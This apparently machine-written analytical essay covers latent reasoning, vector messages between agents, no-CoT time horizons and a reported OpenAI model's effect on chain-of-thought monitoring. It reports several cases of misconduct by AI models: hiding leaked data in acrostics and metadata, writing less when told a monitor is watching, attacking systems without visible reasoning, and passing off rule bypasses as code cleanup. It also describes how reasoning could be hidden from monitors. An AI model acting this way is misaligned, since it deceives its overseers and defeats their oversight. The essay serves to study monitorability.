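The *Titans* paper also proves that its models can solve problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems that a single pass through an ordinary transformer is limited to. Each update to the memory depends on the one before it, so the memory can do some of the reasoning too. A company that allowed this kind of memory but banned reasoning in vectors might struggle to keep the two separate.

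### A software project across several sessions

Suppose an agent spends a month rebuilding a payment system, and today's session has reached 200,000 tokens. The context includes 40 source files, many test logs, a failed attempt to replace a date library, and an instruction not to change the interface that customers use. At the rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the full cache would take about 131 gigabytes. A cache compressed 100-fold would take 1.3 gigabytes, and a page of notes would take a few kilobytes.

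| What comes up next session | With a page of notes | With a compressed cache |
|---|---|---|
| The rule about the interface | Exact, if the agent wrote it down | Probably still there, but nobody can check by reading |
| Why the date library failed | A sentence, perhaps without the error message | Possibly details the agent didn't think to note |
| The exact name of a setting | Correct if copied; otherwise the agent opens the file | Possibly blurred, and the agent may not notice |
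| A half-formed suspicion about one function | Usually lost | May survive |
| The user withdraws the interface rule | Someone deletes the line | There is no line to delete, so the agent needs a later correction |
| The company switches to a new model | The new model reads the same page | The new model needs a fresh cache or a trained translator |

A software project suits written notes unusually well, because the code, the tests and the history of changes are already a written memory. If the notes leave something out, the agent can often reread the right file using a few thousand tokens. A compressed cache should help more when the original material is gone or slow to reread, or when the agent needs a general sense of how 40 files fit together.

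Ordinary tests might miss something like the interface rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* looks at compacted agents' general performance and at whether they still follow constraints that users have set. If compaction affects benchmark scores as little as the title suggests, the near-equal scores above may understate what both notes and compressed caches lose.

A company could keep both, so that the same model continues the work from the cache and people check it by reading the notes. But the agent might then act on information in the cache that doesn't match the notes.

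### Sending a cache instead of a message

Fu and colleagues' method lets one model, the Sharer, pass vectors to another, the Receiver. After both read the same question, a separate network, the fuser, translates the Sharer's cache into a form the Receiver can use and adds it to the Receiver's own cache. In the text version, the Sharer writes a short analysis for the Receiver to read. On one test, writing 80 tokens took 1.3 seconds, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

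With a Receiver of 0.6 billion parameters, vectors beat text by 3.1 to 5.4 points on average, depending on the Sharer, and were about 2.5 times faster. However, the fuser adds 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the Receiver has, and was trained on 500,000 examples. The models that exchanged text received only instructions. The paper's control experiments help separate the effect of the message from that of the fuser's training. The averages below cover four tests.

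| Setup for the 0.6B Receiver | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| On its own | 37.0% |
| On its own, after the same training | 41.5% |
| With text from a different model | 42.6% |
| With vectors from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| With vectors from a different model | 48.0% |

A Receiver paired with a copy of itself gets no outside knowledge, yet it beats text by 3.8 points. Vectors from a different model add only another 1.5 points, so most of the advantage seems to come from the fuser and the extra processing.

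In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) have copies of one model work together without extra training. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. The first three each reason in vectors for up to 80 steps, much as Coconut does, and pass their whole cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text agents of 2.8% in this arrangement and 4.6% in another, with answers about four times faster. The often-quoted 14.6% is the gain over a single model.

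The average gain across the 24 comparisons listed for the first arrangement is about 1.5 percentage points, and nearly a third of the total gain comes from one programming test. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, the latent team scored 56.7% and the text team 53.3%, a difference of about one problem in 30. The solver still wrote about 9,000 tokens, so much of the reasoning remained in words. The latent team took 688 seconds and the text team 2,808, but a single model took only 421 seconds and scored 50%.

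Much of that fourfold speed-up comes from replacing the first three agents' written reasoning, so it overstates what vector messages alone would save. Even if vector messages were four times faster, the effect on a whole research project would depend on how much time agents spend communicating. If messages take up 10% of their time, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/4) = 1.08, or about 8%. If messages take up half, the project runs 1.6 times as fast.

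The advantage could be larger when agents have different information. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), copies of Qwen3-4B answered questions that drew on evidence from several specialists. They got about 22 of 65 questions exactly right when they exchanged caches and 15 when they exchanged text, and took an estimated 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0. But each cache covered everything the specialist had read and its reasoning, while a text message contained only what the specialist wrote. Forwarding the specialist's documents would be a fairer test of text.

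Those caches averaged 279 megabytes. If half a million copies each sent one, the total would be about 140 terabytes, and a larger model's caches would usually be larger. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes choosing between text and caches according to the resources available. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of data sent by including only the most useful layers.

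Agents can send each other caches without hiding anything from people. Zou and colleagues prove that an agent that receives another's cache produces the same outputs as it would if it had received the other agent's outputs directly. If the sender reasoned in writing, its cache is a faster way to deliver a transcript that people can also read. A company could allow these caches and still ban vector thoughts and compressed memories, which have no transcript. It would keep some of the speed, though an overseer would have to read long transcripts instead of short messages.

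The method works most easily between copies of the same model. Fu and colleagues found that the raw caches of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, looked very different until a trained network translated one into the other. Agent-4's copies could therefore exchange caches directly, but Agent-3, their overseer, would need such a translator to read them. A translator might help with monitoring too, but Fu and colleagues tested only whether the Receiver answered questions better, not whether it could report what the Sharer was thinking.

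## How much of a model's ability depends on writing its reasoning down?

Most of the experiments so far compare small models with different architectures. Researchers can also test unmodified frontier models by preventing them from writing any reasoning and measuring how much they can still do. If the models lose most of their ability, they depend heavily on written reasoning, and hidden computation is still far from replacing it.

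This kind of test measures what a model can work out before it has to write something down. A large drop in performance would show how far an ordinary transformer, or one that loops a few times, is from managing without text. It wouldn't prove that neuralese is weak, because the test doesn't measure what Agent-3 could do by feeding vectors back for thousands of steps.

### Three minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), published by Redwood Research, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Its 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, use of software tools, and safety-related questions. Some require a single-token answer, and others require longer text or several turns with a tool. The researchers always used prompts and restrictions on the output format to keep the model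 from writing any reasoning before its answer.

They then estimated how long each question would take a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with human times, and for others the researchers ran small trials with people. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, examples of real human times and asked it to estimate the time. The growth rate stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times.

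The no-CoT time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time without writing any reasoning. To find it, Ward and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. If h is three minutes and k is 1, the model solves 75% of one-minute questions, 50% of three-minute questions and 20% of twelve-minute questions. A model with a three-minute horizon will therefore solve some much longer questions and fail some very short ones.

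GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, and the frontier horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019. Ward and colleagues expect it to reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 if the median trend continues.

They also measured difficulty without relying on human times. They had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times with written reasoning, and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens that led to a correct answer. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 can solve half the time a question that takes o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, or more than a thousand words. This horizon, measured in o3-mini's tokens, doubles every 437 days. But o3-mini is an older and weaker model, and a stronger one might need fewer tokens for the same question.

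The usual figures for models that may write their reasoning come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues at METR measured time horizons on software tasks and found that they doubled every 182 days, about half the doubling time for reasoning in a single pass. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning in a single pass.

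The difference in growth rates is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the no-CoT doubling time is 167 to 691 days, which includes 182 days, so the data don't rule out that unwritten ability is growing just as fast. The interval for the token measure is narrower, at 341 to 571 days, partly because the researchers didn't model uncertainty in the token counts.

The three-minute figure could also be too low or too high. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so they might do better with more practice or better prompts. But some of the questions test factual recall, where a model can match three minutes of a person's work just by knowing the answer. A model that writes a long answer can also use the beginning as notes for the rest.

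### What models can do without notes

This last problem affects any test of unwritten reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares three models with and without written steps, and notes that a model needs a separate forward pass for every token of its answer, even when it writes no reasoning. For most tests without written reasoning, the researchers limited the answer to a few tokens, or 32 at most on some. They allowed 256 for programming because a function takes more than a few tokens to write. With written reasoning, the models could use up to 2,048.

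With the 32-token limit, the models still scored between 68% and 95% on MMLU and ARC, which test general knowledge and school science. Written reasoning matters more on tasks with many dependent steps, such as research projects, so these two tests alone could understate how much models rely on it.

Models depend on written reasoning mainly because they have a limited number of layers. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?", a model must identify the country as France before it can get to Paris. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes studies in which lower layers pick out the relevant statements and higher layers reason with them. As with the rotation puzzle, a model with too few layers can't finish the steps needed to reach the answer.

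The survey also describes a partial remedy from one study. When researchers let lower layers reuse what higher layers had worked out at other positions in the text, accuracy on such questions rose substantially. An ordinary transformer has no such path from higher layers to lower ones, but the feedback models described earlier add a version of it. So some of the failures without written reasoning come from how information moves through the layers, and adding layers is not the only way to fix them.

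### Seven or eight doublings

How large is the gap between a frontier model that writes its reasoning and the same model without it? Joey Yudelson, in *Tentative claim*, a short post about looped transformers, estimated from one of the study's graphs that it is seven or eight doublings for the most recent models. Starting from three minutes, that gives

3 × 2⁷ = 384 minutes, or about 6.4 hours, and
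3 × 2⁸ = 768 minutes, or about 12.8 hours.

By this estimate, a model that can do a day's work when it writes its reasoning down can do about three minutes' work when it doesn't.

Yudelson read numbers off a graph, and the estimate doesn't fit the growth rates very well. A horizon that doubles every 182 days gains about one doubling a year on one that doubles every 373 days. If the two separated after GPT-4 came out in 2023, the gap should have been three or four doublings by 2026. Written reasoning may have improved faster than its long-run trend recently. The comparison may also be uneven, because the horizons with written reasoning come from software tasks and those without it come from a mixture of 43 benchmarks. Still, even three doublings would be an eightfold difference.

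The paper behind the study also compares 35 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. As Yudelson quotes it, doubling the no-CoT horizon takes 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers. Closing the whole gap would then take:

| Measure of size | One doubling | Seven doublings | Eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1.3 times | 6.3 times | 8.2 times |
| Total parameters | 4.2 times | 23,000 times | 97,000 times |

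A model with 100 layers would need about 630 to 820 layers to do without written reasoning what it now does with it. Adding that much depth seems achievable, especially if a company can do it by running the same layers several times, but the number of parameters needed is far out of reach for now. Yudelson first used the layer figure, but later called that framing incorrect and decided that parameters were the better guide.

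The two rows differ so much partly because open-weight models with more layers are usually larger in every other way. Making a model 1.3 times as deep, with no other changes, gives it about 1.3 times as many parameters. But if the two figures come from separate fits to the same models, a model with 1.3 times as many layers typically had around four times as many parameters. It probably also had wider layers, more experts and better training data, and the fit attributes the effects of all these differences to depth.

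*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, written by one of the study's co-authors, says that the experiments with open-weight models had several confounders (other differences between the models that could explain the result) and that the team is "not very confident in the precise number". So 1.3 is best read as a sign that deeper models tend to be more capable without written reasoning. It doesn't show what a company would gain by adding layers and changing nothing else.

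The gap has also been growing. If written reasoning keeps gaining one doubling a year on unwritten reasoning, a company trying to catch up by adding layers would have to multiply its model's layer count by 1.3 each year just to keep the gap from widening.

### Are extra loops as good as extra layers?

A looped transformer adds depth without adding parameters, so the figure of 1.3 may not apply to it. For example, a company could take a model with a three-minute horizon and run all its layers twice.

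- If a second loop is as good as doubling the layers, the horizon doubles about 2.6 times, to 19 minutes.
- If it is worth only what Schwethelm and colleagues measured, the model performs like one with 2^0.46 = 1.38 times as many parameters. At 4.2 times the parameters per doubling, the horizon rises to 3.5 minutes.

The true figure could be between these or outside them. The 0.46 comes from text prediction, and in tests by Saunshi and colleagues, loops helped simple reasoning slightly more than new layers did. A researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon study expects loops to raise the horizon more slowly than layers would, but thinks relatively few loops might still make a worrying difference.

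A layer that runs again has the same weights, so it can only repeat the kinds of operation it has already learned. *Looping Beyond Twice* found a related problem in mixture-of-experts models, which tend to use the same experts in every loop, so the later loops add computation but little that is new. The paper's remedy, LOOM, selects experts separately in each loop. To keep the loops stable, it also limits the size of each change and feeds the original input in again every time.

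Later loops can also do harm. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which a looped model overwrites a correct intermediate result, sometimes after it has already solved the problem. A later layer with its own weights can learn to leave a finished result unchanged, but a looped layer has to use the same weights to update the result in one loop and preserve it in the next.

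InfiLoop addresses this by learning how much of each new change to accept and keeping a running summary of earlier states. With only seven million parameters, it solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus, and it kept improving past 20,000 effective steps. This is the strongest evidence that extensive looping can help. But a model can solve sudokus by applying a small set of fixed rules repeatedly. Designing an experiment requires knowledge of many different things, and looping doesn't help a model store more facts.

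Using parameters as the measure, Yudelson calculated that a model would need about 2³² (four billion) loops to close the gap through looping alone. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, since the formulas come from models with only a few loops, but it changed Yudelson's mind about how worrying looping is by itself. A direct test would be more useful, and Yudelson was running the time-horizon questions on Huginn, the looped model by Geiping and colleagues, to see what its loops add.

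### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

A company can also improve what a model can do without writing its reasoning down, without changing its architecture, by training it to predict text better. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI published a study of this, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues. The study examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data affect what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

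Two of these influences, lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some architectural changes, made models better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over its written reasoning. This fits Ward and colleagues' explanation of the two trends, which is that reinforcement learning has mostly taught models to use text well, while what a model can do in a single pass improves mainly through pretraining and design.

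Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has never seen. Its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (the sum of log pᵢ over all N tokens),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. In base 2, the logarithms are −1 and −3, so the log-perplexity is 2 and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

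Lower perplexity should go with stronger unwritten reasoning, because during pretraining a model has to predict each token in one pass, without writing notes first. If a text contains "37 × 24 = 888", the model predicts the answer well only if it can work out the product in its layers. People often leave out steps when they write proofs, code and ordinary arguments. Each time a model learns to predict what comes after a missing step, it gets a little better at doing that step without writing it down.

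In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on LessWrong on December 5, 2026, draganover compiled evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The post adds that architectural improvements can raise this ability further. draganover wants all frontier companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done.

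A correlation across models has the same weakness as the layer estimate. A model with lower perplexity is usually larger and deeper and has seen more text, and any of these might make it better at silent reasoning. But this matters less here, because a company that wants a better base model will normally improve several of them together, so silent reasoning will improve whichever one is responsible.

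### Pretraining is speeding up

The link became more important in 2026 because perplexity began to fall much faster. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on.

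In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 had almost the same perplexity as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from written reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Pretraining started to get better again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is very large.

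This suggests that the forecast of 25 minutes by 2030 may be too low. The newest model Ward and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5, and Mowshowitz notes that its perplexity is similar to GPT-4.5's. Their trend therefore includes nearly three years in which OpenAI's base models barely improved, and it ends before most of the acceleration. If models' ability without written reasoning improves as perplexity falls, the best models of December 2026 probably have horizons well above three minutes.

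The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend, but mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change can shift the scores, but it would affect the comparison between early and late models more than the fall during 2026.

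### A matter of degree

A model that reasons in English still does part of its thinking without writing it down, and that part grows as the model improves, even if the company never adds neuralese. *AI 2027* instead treats thinking in English as something a model either does or doesn't do.

On a task that takes a person eight hours, a model that can do three minutes' worth of work between notes has to write at least 160 notes. With a horizon of 25 minutes, 20 would be enough. Real models write far more than this, partly because a horizon is the task length at which they fail half the time, and a model with a 50% chance of failing at each of 160 steps would almost never complete the task. Still, as the silent steps get longer, the readable chain of thought can contain less of the reasoning.

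A model that can do more in each pass needs less text for the same work, so requiring it to write its longer reasoning in English should slow it down less. A company might then find that keeping the reasoning readable reduces the model's capability very little, because the model no longer writes down much of what people wanted to read.

A company that wanted to keep a model's unwritten reasoning from improving would also have to limit pretraining, which would slow its progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when the perplexity of their base models stays the same. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that holds for frontier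 companies, a limit on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by about half at most.

Ivanov is unsure whether it holds, particularly if companies had to rely on later training and longer reasoning alone. Later training might also improve silent reasoning somewhat, even at a fixed perplexity. But a loss of up to half is much larger than the 7–22% in extra training compute that the best comparison of looped and ordinary models implied. Giving up better pretraining to keep reasoning readable may therefore reduce capability more than giving up an architecture would.

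## What does OpenAI's Astra show about the tradeoff?

GPT-6 Astra is the first commercial model for which a leading company has reportedly had to weigh readable reasoning against a better architecture. On September 1, 2026, two days before its release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance, but that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the outlet that the technique was recurrent depth, also called looping.

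Many AI safety researchers were horrified. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, responded with an expletive.

Greenblatt had helped investigate an incident in July in which several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, and would have learned much less if the models had reasoned in vectors. Greenblatt worried more that OpenAI would keep adding hidden reasoning until its models hardly needed words.

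Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wanted to prevent "confused reporting" from setting off a race toward unmonitorable AI, and gave one figure, that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's who had called the report very bad if true, called the reply great news. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo was less relieved and warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

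Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Pachocki all co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which calls models that think in human language a unique opportunity for AI safety. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the paper also asks developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI evaluated and reported Astra's monitorability when it released the model on September 3.

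### What OpenAI has confirmed

Much of what people say about Astra's architecture comes from press reports or guesswork.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, on X |
| Astra does not think in neuralese | OpenAI researchers, on X |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it | OpenAI's launch documents |
| Astra loops part of its network | The Information's anonymous source |
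| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable | OpenAI researchers, as Kahn reports their replies |
| OpenAI used looping to make the model more efficient | Kahn |
| Astra runs three or four loops | A guess by a co-author of the no-CoT time-horizon study, based on Pachocki's figure |

Pachocki didn't deny the looping. Raschka considers it highly likely but notes that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. Pachocki's figure could also mean that Astra has up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

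The number of loops is also hard to infer from the figure. If GPT-4 has 100 layers, Astra could have 50 layers that run four times, 100 that run twice, or 200 that run once, and each would be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Pachocki also didn't say whether the depth is for a single token or for a whole response, which can be far deeper if the loops share a KV cache.

"Within a factor of two" also allows a model to be shallower than GPT-4. If Sol has half of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is four times as deep as Sol, the model it replaced. Comparing Astra with Sol is more useful for judging what changed in September than comparing Astra with GPT-4, but Pachocki's figure is too imprecise to show how much their depths differ.

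### How much harder is Astra to monitor?

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed the drop in monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch. The details are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

In the first group of tests, nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. Astra did a task, and Sol, as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra did, such as whether it cheated on a coding problem. Sol was given only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or everything. On average, when the monitor had only the chain of thought or had everything, it did worse with Astra than with another Sol for most lengths. When it had only actions and outputs, it did better with Astra.

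The better result for actions is partly due to Astra being worse at hiding what it does. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures while writing up a conference. Sol hid them in acrostics, image metadata and captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text. OpenAI concludes that Astra was just as willing to hide the leak but less skilled at it.

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In three of the tests, the gap largely disappears when the chains are long. It remains in two others, where the testers make a change that shifts Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seems unrelated to the change.

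The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluations. The table combines its results with OpenAI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its chain of thought, at 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
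| Monitor reading the chain of thought catches deliberate wrong answers, when the model has orders to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The first two rows measure how well a model can control what it writes while thinking. In one example, the testers told Astra to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning, and it worked through a physics problem that way. In another, they told it not to think about the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the right answer. A model with this much control could, in principle, keep incriminating content out of its chain of thought.

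Astra also did some of this without instructions to hide anything. The testers had it attack a decoy system, and a monitor reading only its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the testers told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. Astra carried out a few successful attacks without writing any reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them.

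Astra's ability to hide its reasoning is also limited. OpenAI gave it a software job along with a secret mathematics problem that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of these problems, but a monitor that could see everything always detected it. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. This is probably too optimistic, because reasoning can also be hidden in text that is related to the job. Notes on how a company's servers work could help with both the assigned job and sabotage, and a monitor would have no grounds to flag them.

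People can still generally understand what Astra writes. The UK institute found Astra's style more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. The institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, and it had limited time for the work.

### Was it the loops?

In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. That control rose along with what Astra can do without written reasoning, and it builds up during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had earlier found that models have less control over their reasoning after additional post-training, so something about the training or the model has changed.

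Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between them and the private reasoning it tries to leave alone.
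- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

None of these is the architecture. But the system card's statement about architecture concerns control over the chain of thought, not what Astra can work out without writing. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes do increase what a model can work out without writing.

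The rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 8.6-fold, or 3.1 doublings. At the rate Ward and colleagues measured for frontier models, an increase that large would take a little over three years. They expected a horizon of 25 minutes only by 2030, though for a broad mix of tasks, not just competition mathematics. The UK institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its result.

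Based on the public figures, loops could account for nearly all of the jump in horizon or almost none of it. If Astra is four times as deep as Sol, and depth helps as much as it seemed to in the comparison of open-weight models, the horizon would double about 5.3 times, more than enough to explain the jump. If the extra depth comes from loops, and loops help only as much as Schwethelm and colleagues found for text prediction, the horizon would grow by less than half a doubling. Both rates are uncertain, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra really is four times as deep.

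### A test of mental arithmetic

An independent test called LatentMathBench, published on LessWrong, tries to learn more from the outside. Each puzzle gives starting values for a few variables and then a long list of updates, for example:

a = 8, b = 9, c = 2, d = 3
b = b − d
d = a + 1
b = b − c

After these three lines, b is 4 and d is 9. The real lists are much longer. The model must track the values as it reads, then reply with only the final value of one variable. Most of OpenAI's other models have a setting that turns reasoning off. For Astra, the author used a prompt that suppresses reasoning and checked that the model produced no reasoning tokens.

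At a 50% success rate, Astra could follow lists about four times as long as Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4. The author found this surprising for a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth, and suggested that Astra's loops might share a cache, which would let it carry each result forward as it reads.

The author then noticed that on some long lists with a single variable, Astra could predict the final value without doing all the steps. This is possible because multiplication and division can discard information. For example, dividing a one-digit number by 7 and rounding down always gives 0 or 1, so a model can make a good guess while ignoring the earlier lines.

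The author therefore made two new versions. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive-or, an operation on binary digits. These can produce any value, so the most obvious tricks don't work. All the models did worse on the new versions, but Astra still led the others by roughly a factor of three.

This is good evidence that Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models could, and the evidence doesn't depend on competition problems that might be in the training data. It also shows that a model's depth relative to GPT-4 is a poor predictor of what it can do this way.

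It is weak evidence about the architecture, because a model doesn't need one layer for each update. It can combine 64 swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, which takes six rounds instead of 64 steps. Better training could teach a model to do this with the same number of layers.

Astra's limit doesn't rule out cache sharing either. Even a model that could carry results forward indefinitely would eventually fail on long enough lists because of small errors at each step. The test also covers only OpenAI's models. The author tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but the requests were blocked, so it isn't known whether Astra's result is unusual among the best models of 2026.

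### What did looping gain OpenAI?

If the reports are right, OpenAI found looping worthwhile in a model to which it was devoting enormous computing power. Until then, the best evidence for looping came from much smaller models.

Kahn writes that studies have shown looped transformers matching ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. This conflicts with the equal-compute comparisons described earlier, in which the best saving was 15–18%. The larger figures would be more plausible as savings in parameters, and so in memory. Hashim likewise describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

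A model that does more in each pass may also save its users time and money by writing shorter chains of thought, though Astra's shorter chains are the main reason it is harder to monitor. Kahn adds that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its output.

Comparing Astra with Sol doesn't isolate the effect of the loops. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, while Sol scored 7.8%, but Astra's lead on coding benchmarks was much smaller. Raschka thinks better training methods and data were probably the main reasons for Astra's success. Isolating the effect of the loops would require comparing Astra with an unlooped model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. The largest models in the comparisons of that kind described earlier had 54 billion parameters.

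It is also hard to estimate how much capability OpenAI gave up by limiting the looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable. The loss may have been large. But Loopie, Nanbeige and the *SMELT* models stop at two loops for reasons unrelated to monitoring. If the same holds for frontier models, OpenAI may have given up very little, because it would have stopped at a few loops anyway.

As another rough check, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer version, on November 17, 2026. So any advantage OpenAI gets from its architecture isn't enough to put it ahead of everyone else. If Fable 5.2 is an ordinary transformer, a company can reach the top without loops. But Fable 5.2's architecture isn't public, and Anthropic might be using loops too.

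### Astra and Agent-3

Thomas Larsen's first reaction to the report was that reality was moving faster than *AI 2027*, where neuralese arrives in March 2027. The reported design is quite different from the scenario's.

| | Agent-3 in *AI 2027* | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Where the vectors go | From one token to the next, for as long as the model thinks | Reportedly through the same layers again, within one token |
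| Hidden serial depth | Grows with the length of the reasoning | Within a factor of two of GPT-4's, if Pachocki's figure covers whole responses |
| Written reasoning | A scratchpad alongside the vectors | Still necessary for long problems |
| Long-term memory | Bundles of vectors | Looping doesn't add this |
| Messages between copies | Vectors | Looping doesn't add this |
| AI research | Better than any human at coding, with a multiplier of 4 that rises to 10 | Below the "High" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework |

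So far, Astra is more like a larger ordinary model than like Agent-3. As Raschka points out, running layers again doesn't stop a model from writing its reasoning. A model that does more in each pass may need fewer written steps, but the same is true of a bigger model. A company that wanted to avoid any reduction in written steps would have to avoid bigger models too.

In one respect, Astra is closer to another danger that *AI 2027* mentions, in which models keep writing English but the English becomes a less honest record. When Astra gets around a rule in an impossible coding task, it often describes the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more openly says it is bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but says it is consistent with more motivated reasoning. In the scenario, this kind of problem arises when companies train chains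 of thought to look nice, which OpenAI says it has tried to avoid.

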